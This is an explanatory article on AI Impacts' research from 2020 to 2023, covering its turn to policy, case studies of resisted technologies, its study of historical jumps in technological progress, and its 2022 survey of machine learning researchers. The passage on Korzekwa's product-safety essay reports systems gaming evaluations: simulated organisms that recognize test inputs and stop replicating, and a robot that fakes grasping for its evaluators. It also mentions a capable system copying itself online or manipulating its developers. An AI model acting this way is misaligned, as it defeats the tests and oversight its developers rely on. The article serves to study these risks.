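# AI Impacts, 2020 to 2023: the discontinuities report, the 2022 survey and the essays on slowing down AI

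## The organization and its turn toward policy, 2020 to 2023

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that tries to answer factual questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Katja Grace, whose background is in philosophy and economics, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, started it in 2014. According to AI Impacts, it grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes using structured arguments. The founders turned to AI when they saw how little anyone had researched or written about its risks. They found the structured arguments fragile and replaced them with a "knowledge web", a collection of pages that each covered one question or body of evidence. Unlike published papers, these were pages the staff meant to revise continuously as evidence came in and disagreements shifted. AI Impacts considered public discussion of the subject scattered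 and not very credible, and thought that collecting and organizing existing knowledge could improve both policy and the choice of research.

The project is motivated by concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. People who worry about this risk from AI fear that machines more capable than humans could act against human interests, and that nobody could then undo the mistake. The date when such machines arrive matters to them because it limits how much safety research and lawmaking can happen first. How quickly AI improves just before then matters too. If progress is gradual, researchers can study failures in weaker systems and governments can react to them, but after a sudden jump the first serious failure might come from a system already too powerful to correct. Interest in when human-level AI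 will come and how much warning there will be led the group to study sudden jumps in past technologies and to survey machine learning researchers.

### Staff, roles and money

In 2022 the group grew from two full-time staff to seven, hiring from more than 250 applicants, and had six interns between May and September, according to its year-end update (Stewart and Grace, 2022). The newcomers included Harlan Stewart, Zach Stein-Perlman and Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote much of the work described below.

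The same update announced that Grace and her colleague Rick Korzekwa had traded some responsibilities. Korzekwa was now director and made the decisions about running the organization, while Grace was lead researcher and kept a veto. The announcement does not give their earlier titles, though it implies that Grace had been running the group. Her user page on the group's wiki, AI Impacts' *Katja Grace*, already listed her as lead researcher on October 18, 2022, so she may have used that title all along, or the exchange may have happened some months before it was announced.

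Grants paid for the growth. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $364,893 for three months of support. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had encouraged the 2022 survey, and AI Impacts expected it to cover the survey's cost of about $30,000, but FTX collapsed before the money arrived. At the end of 2022 the group had about $662,000, which Stewart and Grace estimated would last five to eight months. They were looking for another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $620,000 over two years.

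### From reference pages to policy

AI Impacts had always counted policy-makers among its intended readers, but it mostly offered them evidence and forecasts. In a hiring post of March 2022, Grace still defended that focus. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, she argued that understanding the situation was worth more, at the margin, than work on technical safety or governance. The group's output in 2022 included a literature review on the cognitive abilities of honeybees, a database of inducement prizes and a review of American opinion polls on AI. In December, Grace published an essay arguing that people worried about AI should take the option of slowing it down more seriously.

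By the spring of 2023 the balance had shifted toward strategy. The research section of that year's first newsletter (AI Impacts, 2023) opened with writing on the subject: Grace's essay, a post by Stein-Perlman on ways of framing AI strategy, and a study by Stewart of Alexander Fleming's early warnings about antibiotic resistance. Stein-Perlman also summarized a survey of the American public, claiming in the title that the public supports regulating AI for safety. The group continued its older kind of work too, with an estimate of the world's computing capacity in AI chips and a report on chaos theory. It had by then moved all its research pages to a public wiki. The pages had always worked like one, so the change was smaller than it might seem, but it clearly separated them from the blog, where staff argued for their own opinions.

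Korzekwa (2023) made one of those arguments in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. Many of the proposals he had seen treated AI roughly as regulators treat cars, where a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road. Under these proposals, a developer builds the system, somebody evaluates it, and it is then either put into use or sent back for more work. Korzekwa thought this approach fails for advanced AI in two places.

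One weak point is the evaluation, because a system's behavior under test is an unreliable guide to its behavior in use. He gave examples. The researcher Charles Ofria, running a simulation of evolution, tried to remove any mutation that made his digital organisms replicate faster, and measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop replicating during the test. In another experiment, a simulated robot trained on human feedback to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The other weak point is the timing. A capable system could do harm during development, for example by copying itself over the internet or manipulating the people who work on it. A rule that grants influence only to systems that have passed a test does not stop a system from gaining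 influence without permission.

The examples show that passing a test can mean very little, but they come from toy systems and do not show how often the problem arises. In early 2023, Korzekwa's evidence for the danger before release was mostly theory and analogies, such as computer worms and phishing. He acknowledged that product safety rules might be useful in combination with others, and he declined to propose an alternative because he did not know which ones were viable.

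Some legal writers still favor the model he criticized. An essay in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argues for strict review before release, like that for drugs and medical devices, backed by lawsuits after harm occurs. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht agrees with Korzekwa's conclusion for a different reason. Leicht argues that the same general abilities of a model produce both its benefits and its dangers, so lawmakers have to trade one against the other, and product regulation gives them no way to do that.

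AI Impacts told its subscribers that Stewart, Heninger and Korzekwa had answered two US government requests for comment in the second quarter of 2023. One, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, concerned AI accountability. The other came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the same quarter, Time published Grace's article on the idea of an AI arms race, and the staff began case studies of ethics boards in medicine and of voluntary environmental standards.

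### Resisted technological temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* best combined the organization's new interest in policy with its old habit of collecting historical cases. It addressed the belief that a profitable technology is bound to arrive. The project covers cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. A company that drops a product because it might hurt strangers therefore counts, but one that does so for fear of losing money does not. The project aimed to find out when ethical concerns and risks to other people can overcome large concrete incentives, to help predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development.

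The method was simple. The researchers looked for possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, chose a promising one, and answered a standard list of questions about it, including how much value the actors gave up and why. Heninger completed three. The project's overview page, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has these estimates:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
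|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organizations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protest grows into national movements; accidents shift opinion |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for Covid-19 | Boards get blamed for harm but earn little credit for benefit |

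Geoengineering here means spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In AI Impacts' geoengineering case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger put the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the global benefit. He argued that countries have held back because research has been restrained. Until 2006 a taboo kept the subject mostly out of journals, which published one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published on it, and by 2009 the number had risen above 50. Researchers also attempted two outdoor experiments after 2010, but still have not carried one out, because most climate scientists oppose the idea, which makes funding scarce, and because environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Large countries will not risk geoengineering without such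 experiments.

The trillions in the table, however, are a benefit to the whole world that no single actor could collect. Heninger thought a large country was the most likely to act, and he estimated its net gain at around $10 billion a year, a hundredth of the table's lower figure. The project defines a temptation by what the actor itself could capture, so the smaller figure is the relevant one.

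The nuclear case is stronger, because countries with access to the same technology made different choices. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy closed its four plants by 1990, after a post-Chernobyl referendum, and Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. No ban was necessary in the United States, where reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts' nuclear study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), attributes this increase to safety rules that became ever stricter and often changed.

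Heninger's American estimate starts from a market of about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. He supposed that a fifth of it moved from coal to nuclear power and that, under better rules, nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour:

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Avoided climate damage would add some $30 billion, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. This exceeds the range in the overview table, and it depends heavily on the comparison with coal. Coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so the calculation amounts to replacing all of it with nuclear power. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save little money directly and about 2,000 lives. For Germany, Heninger could use a published study by economists, which found that closing half the country's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating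 costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths, while avoiding $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, which gives an answer much sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. None took place for a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several on ordinary evidence. The resulting loss is hard to estimate, but the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that such trials would have brought forward licensing by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. That agrees with the range in the table if each death took away six or seven years of life. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) points out that researchers would also have been infecting healthy people with a deadly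 and novel virus. Ethics boards have not stopped challenge trials altogether. About 30 new ones begin each year, some 2% of infectious disease trials, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) summarized the project's lessons and warned that his writing sounded more confident than he was. He gave the most weight to social norms. He thought a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps ceased to exist. He also noted that blocking the use of a technology slows its improvement, because builders learn to make things cheaply by making many of them. He was most unsure about who could have captured the value. He did not know whether the temptations were closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, or whether Pfizer would have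 earned more from an earlier vaccine.

The three cases support the geoengineering study's modest claim that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be created. They cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers chose cases in which it seemed to have succeeded and did not count those in which people gave in to temptation. The causes of restraint are also uncertain. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a separate review of protest movements, credits protest with 10–30% of the influence behind Germany's nuclear exit and 30–60% of that behind the cancellation of one prominent geoengineering experiment, which leaves much to other causes. Heninger nonetheless relied more heavily on the cases in a later AI Impacts post, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, where he cited them as long-term pauses that existing institutions had achieved.

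These precedents may not transfer to AI, and Korzekwa raised several reasons himself. The taboo on geoengineering held back a young field, while AI already had a large literature and many people who had built careers in it. Inspectors can recognize a nuclear plant under construction, but a data center training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. A safety regime that fails occasionally may be tolerable for power plants but fatal for AI, if a single system can endanger the world. A reader commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* added that AI pays back its investors far faster than a reactor does, which should make restrictions harder to pass.

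Drug development may be the closer parallel. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* observed that drug regulators oversee the research as well as the finished product. Korzekwa agreed, and saw an advantage in review boards, whose members can use judgment where a written rule would have to define exactly what it forbids. The fact that drug rules already cover development also somewhat weakens his case against product safety.

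Restraint on a technology can also end. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which advocates against new reactors, describes a revival of nuclear power that almost exclusively serves AI companies' demand for electricity.

### After 2023

The interest in policy continued for a while. In May 2024 Heninger published a series on the American environmental movement and advised other movements to avoid becoming as partisan. That year AI Impacts also ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, and Grace and Nathan Young set out ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. AI Impacts then published less. In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on the surveys, published a reanalysis of the 2023 round. The next post, *FAQ*, did not appear until October 31, 2025. In it Grace defended the survey's methods and promised results from a 2024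 round soon. It was still the newest post on the blog in May 2026.

The staff has shrunk as well. AI Impacts' site lists Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles, and places Korzekwa, Stewart, Heninger and Stein-Perlman among past contributors. It names no director. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization where Weinstein-Raun is a senior researcher, said on its team page in February 2026 that he was also acting director of AI Impacts, which would make that post part-time. AI Impacts' list of people does not include him.

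## The search for sudden jumps in technological progress

AI Impacts studied how often other technologies had suddenly leapt ahead of their trends, to judge whether AI might do the same. Besides changing when human-level AI arrives, a leap might give the new system's owner a great deal of power at once, and forecasts that extend present trends would give little warning. AI Impacts reasoned that if a leap is likely, researchers should ask how to predict and prepare for one, rather than when current progress will reach human level.

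AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* splits the problem into a general part and a part specific to AI. It puts the chance of a jump quite low for a technology about which nothing in particular is known. It then reviews arguments that AI is an exception and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The general part needed historical evidence, which AI Impacts examined in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Grace, Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were its main authors and last changed it substantially in April 2020. The investigation covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the brightness of lamps.

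### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers began by looking for examples of sudden jumps. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs and offered bounties. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported payments of $50 to $500 for a strong example. At that time AI Impacts listed only two large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports around ninety suggestions, about fifty of which the group had not investigated or had not finished investigating.

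For each case, the researchers needed a metric with historical data. A better cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might for example raise the amount each worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaned cotton or change the number of injuries. The researchers favored metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and ruled out contrived ones, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

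They then decided what the trend had been before each new record. They assumed a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly had another shape, and they took the average rate of progress between two earlier points instead of fitting a line through all of them. When progress sped up, they waited for two fast points in a row before starting a new trend. For a linear trend, the size of a jump in years is

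size = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years elapsed.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. At that rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a record that stands still for a century and then rises to exactly where the old trend would have put it does not count as a jump.

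An exponential trend grows by a constant percentage each year, so the same calculation applies to logarithms:

size = (log of new value − log of last value) / yearly rise in the log − years elapsed.

AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. One researcher then judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point can fall a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

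### The ten largest clear cases

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced large, robust jumps. The sizes below come from AI Impacts.

| Year | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
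| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First nonstop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of military payload | About 500 |
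| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Korzekwa (2020) noted in *Description vs simulated prediction* that the record for the longest suspension bridge span grew by an average of 3.8 meters a year from 1826 to 1929. The George Washington Bridge then beat the record by more than 500 meters, equal to over 130 years of growth at that rate.

The nuclear jump is the largest after the pyramid's, and the least sensitive to how one draws the trend. The metric is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of the explosive. AI Impacts' data begin with gunpowder, at 0.5 in the year 800, and reach 1.85 with the best chemical explosive of 1942. The first nuclear weapons came in at about 4,500. On an exponential trend that gives

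(ln 4,500 − ln 1.85) / [(ln 1.85 − ln 0.5) / 1,142] − 3 ≈ 6,800 years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still finds a jump equal to more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend is linear, or if it is exponential and excludes gunpowder. It attributes the jump mainly to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds. Grace added that by the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, the weapons were already worth a huge effort, and that the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

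Yet early nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that an additional early bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost-effectiveness may not have jumped because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually many small ones to find. If so, progress should be smoothest on the measures that matter most.

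The jump in the speed of ocean crossings in 1919 had a different cause. The fastest ocean liners had gone from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, a gain of about 0.22 knots a year. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, which AI Impacts calculated was 351 years ahead of the trend for ships. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but the record included only craft that could cover some 1,600 miles of ocean, so sixteen years of gains in speed appeared in it at once. Grace pointed out that the Wright brothers' first airplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the liners in 1903, too little to count as a discontinuity.

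The intercontinental missile passed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace thought anyone comparing the trends for rockets and airplanes could have predicted this jump in speed. AI could produce jumps of the same kind, because a steadily improving system may be useless for a job until it can do every part of it.

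The Great Eastern, a passenger ship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, shows how much can depend on the choice of curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for ships in general. Against an exponential trend in their size, the Great Eastern was 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 by weight. But the cargo capacity of the warships fits a hyperbola better,

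tonnage = [1 / (c × year + d)]^(1/3),

where c and d are constants. This curve rises to infinity in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it. By weight the corresponding figure is 13. The ship was also a commercial failure, and AI Impacts suspected that poor business sense explained part of its size.

Nuño Sempere also studied the Great Eastern, independently, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He measured ships by length and found that nobody built a longer one until 1899, which makes the Great Eastern 41 years early. Its record for gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, lasted about as long, until 1901. The 400-year figure is therefore an estimate of how long progress at the old rate would have taken, and a poor guide to how long the world took to catch up.

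Sempere also examined the time needed to travel around the Earth and found four jumps, whose sizes depended on how he measured progress. The shift to liners and trains in 1870 was 740 years ahead of the trend when he counted days saved, and 1,986 years ahead when he treated every halving of the time as equal. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead on the first measure and 27.5 years ahead on the second. A linear trend would eventually predict negative travel times, so the second, logarithmic measure seems more sensible here, but much of the early data is thin.

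### How common jumps were, and where they occurred

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more across the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Twelve trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. These large robust jumps made up 14% of progress in the average trend, and 38% in trends that had any. They occurred on average about once per trend per thousand years.

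These figures include some double counting. The ten events produced 14 jumps because the Pyramid of Djoser appears in three height trends, and the Great Eastern and the 1919 flight appear in two trends each. The three height records were identical until long after the pyramid. Treating them as a single trend would leave 10 in 36, or 28%.

Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". They were concentrated in what AI Impacts called product features, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. This fits the idea that people improve the things they care about in small steps, though the people who assigned the categories knew the results.

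Jumps also tended to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace inferred that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but she called this a quick observation that needed checking. Part of the link may arise because, when a trend turns steeply upward, the first record on the new path will often lie well above the old one, and the method will count it as a jump.

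Several famous inventions did not produce a robust jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but the data are poor and earlier, obscure gins may have brought larger gains. Penicillin arrived when American deaths from syphilis were already falling, and the drug it replaced was about as effective, though much more unpleasant to take. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that the neural network AlexNet mislabeled only 16.4% of the pictures in a 2012 contest in which every other team got at least 25% wrong, but this was only a few years ahead of the trend.

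In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) later tried to explain why so many candidate jumps turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. Lesser-known advances had usually come shortly before the famous one. The argon flash and improved electrical lamps preceded the laser, and steamships were rapidly getting faster when the telegraph crossed the Atlantic. He also observed that first versions are nearly always bad but improve quickly. The first transatlantic cable took about a day to send a very short text and failed within weeks. Applied to AI, this would mean that a new capability first appears in a weak system and that a dangerous or valuable system follows soon after. The exception he found was the atomic bomb, which worked as a weapon from the start because a government had spent billions to ensure that it would. Korzekwa had not tested these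 patterns statistically and put the chance that at least one was mostly wrong at about 50%.

### What the frequencies imply for AI

The researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps, so the 32% figure does not measure the frequency for technology in general. AI Impacts described its results as a loose upper bound. This bound is also uncertain, because the group examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

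Sempere tried to avoid the problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't made with jumps in mind. He judged, mostly from Wikipedia entries, that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that closer study would confirm a third of them as large and robust. That gave 4 in 50, which he rounded to about 10%. He raised the estimate to about 30% for AI but admitted he had no principled method for the adjustment.

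A member of AI Impacts replied in the comments that the group's 32% was the share of already promising candidates that careful measurement confirmed, whereas Sempere had estimated how many technologies look promising in the first place. AI Impacts had investigated eight of his 50 technologies. Sempere had called seven of those eight plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. The reply also noted that some of his categories, such as robotics, cover many technologies, so a jump somewhere in the category is little evidence of a jump in any one of them. Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are much weaker, and his 10% depends on a guess about how many cases careful measurement would confirm.

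The result also depends on which jumps were judged robust. Grace made that judgment herself, and expected that more work might change one or two items on her list but not more than three. Sempere thought the filter discarded real jumps that lack good records. His example was the fall in book prices after the printing press was invented. AI Impacts had left it out because prices seem to have fallen similarly not long before, when paper replaced parchment, and because the data were too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

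Another commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* rejected the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress. The commenter argued that almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution, can be made to look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, and that it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for other people. Progress in large ships may have been gradual for European shipbuilders, but it was hardly gradual for the Aztecs. This is a good objection if the concern is how governments and the public will cope, since few of them follow the technical measures. It is a weaker objection to AI Impacts' narrower aim of finding out how far one can trust an extrapolation.

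Only two of the 38 trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI. Neither had a jump of ten years, but the image contest had been running for just two years before AlexNet. The winning error rates were about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. At that pace, a ten-year jump in 2012 would have required a program that made no mistakes. AI Impacts also found no jump using the logarithm or the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, but two years of results are a weak basis for estimating the normal rate of progress.

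### Ten years in a fast-moving field

A threshold of ten years suits trends that unfold over centuries, but it can hide important changes in a short, steep trend. Land speed records, from AI Impacts' own collection, are an example. When jet-propelled cars appeared, the annual gain rose from 1.8 miles an hour to 164. Yet the new records followed one another so closely that none was a jump of ten years or more, measured against linear progress across all records.

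In the comments on Sempere's post, one participant imagined that the United States had been running a secret AI project for five years at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate the computing power used for AI was then growing, that ten-thousandfold difference amounted to slightly under four years of progress. The participant used this figure to argue that a large jump in AI was unlikely. The figure also implies that a project of this size could appear without warning and not count as even a moderate jump.

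Current measures of AI have the same property. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A September 2026 data insight from Epoch put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Under AI Impacts' formula, the new record was worth

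5 / 14 ≈ 0.36 years,

or roughly four months of progress, before subtracting the time since the last record.

By this measure there was nothing close to a jump. But even a moderate jump would take a gain of at least 140 points at once, and a large one 1,400. A model that gained 28 points overnight would match the progress of the preceding two years and still fall far short of the threshold. Such a gain would be a serious surprise for a government that needs two years to pass a law. The investigation's frequencies are almost no help in estimating how likely it is, because AI Impacts did not tabulate jumps of less than ten years' progress.

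An index can also be smooth because it averages narrower trends, and Grace raised the possibility that jumps in those trends cancel out. A participant in the discussion of Sempere's post applied this idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as the largest language model before it, but its accuracy at predicting text seemed to follow the existing trend. The participant doubted that GPT-3 was a jump in anything important, but argued that a model could be unremarkable at predicting text and still leap ahead in reasoning or writing code. A jump in any one strategically important ability would be enough to matter for safety.

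*Jolting Technologies* (2025) looks for periods of unusually rapid change instead of single leaps. It treats capability as a function of time, C(t), with rate of improvement C′(t) and acceleration C″(t). This approach might have identified the jet cars that AI Impacts' threshold missed. But it needs more data, because small errors in the scores become larger errors in the rate of change and still larger ones in the acceleration.

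## The 2022 survey of machine learning researchers

Past technologies offer only indirect evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, so AI Impacts also surveyed machine learning researchers. It ran its first survey with outside collaborators in 2016. It ran a second between June 12 and August 3, 2022, repeating most of the questions almost word for word so that it could compare the answers.

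AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew its sample from everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team randomly set aside half of these researchers for a different survey and emailed those in the other half whose addresses it could find. Of about 4,271 people contacted, 738 answered at least some questions, a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, the team showed each person only a random subset of the questions, so most results come from far fewer than 738 people.

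Keeping the old wording mattered because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but they changed the definitions, and AI Impacts thought much of their data could not be compared directly with its own.

### The forecast date

The main forecast concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the forecast leaves out the chance that, say, a large war delays the technology.

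Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability against time. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, to each person's points. It then averaged the curves with equal weight:

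F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives to HLMI within t years. The aggregate forecast is the time at which F(t) reaches 50%.

That time was 36.6 years, which AI Impacts reported as 2059. In 2016 it had been 45 years, or 2061. Announcing the results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) noted that the wait had become about eight years shorter. Six of those years were the time that had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date had moved only two years earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later journal article on the surveys by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, gives the 2022 date as 2060, one year earlier than in 2016.

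The form of the question made a much bigger difference. The aggregate was 29 years for people who gave years and 46 years for people who gave probabilities.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about full automation of labor, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the answers had put this in 2138, much later than HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. AI Impacts had not analyzed the new answers by August 2022, and Grace warned that leaving them out biased the headline figure. When Grace and colleagues published them, the date was 2164, more than a century after the one for HLMI. It was also 26 years later than in 2016, so by this measure researchers had come to expect slower progress.

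Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. People in the other group had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" did not.

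### Views on risk

AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2022, 559 people answered. The means from the other two surveys are included for comparison.

| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 27% | 24% | 23% |
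| On balance good | 20% | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The mean for "extremely bad" was nearly three times the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. Respondents disagreed widely about this outcome, with 48% giving it at least a 10% chance and 25% giving it zero. On average, they still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

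Grace worried that some people might call a merely disastrous outcome "extremely bad", so in 2022 she added two direct questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, from 149 people. The other, narrower question asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this. The median answer was 10%, from 162 people.

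This looks like a mistake, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. But different people answered the two questions, and Grace pointed out that the median lay close to the divide between those who said 5% and those who said 10%. AI Impacts also suggested that a more specific story can seem more likely than a vague one. The 2023 survey produced the same two medians from larger groups, and its details support Grace's explanation: 47% of the 1,321 people who got the broad question gave at least 10%, against 51% of the 661 who got the narrow one. That difference of four percentage points doubled the median, and with groups of this size it could be due to chance.

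In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority, up from 49% in 2016, and the share choosing "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. AI Impacts defined this research broadly, including work on making AI easier to interpret and on policies to spread its benefits, so people could support it without fearing extinction. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine may pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers do not want. About 58% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. But only 27% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable.

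### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 writers in The New York Times, The Economist, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico cited the survey. It also led to a popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin traced versions of the claim to the website of Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the ethics of technology, and to a Time article by the physicist Max Tegmark.

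The claim generalizes from the people who replied to all AI researchers, though 83% of those contacted did not reply. It is also wrong about the question, because the 48% figure concerns "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction only as an example. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or disempowerment from AI, the median answer was no higher than 5%. Only the question about losing control had a median of 10%, and it also covered disempowerment, which people could survive.

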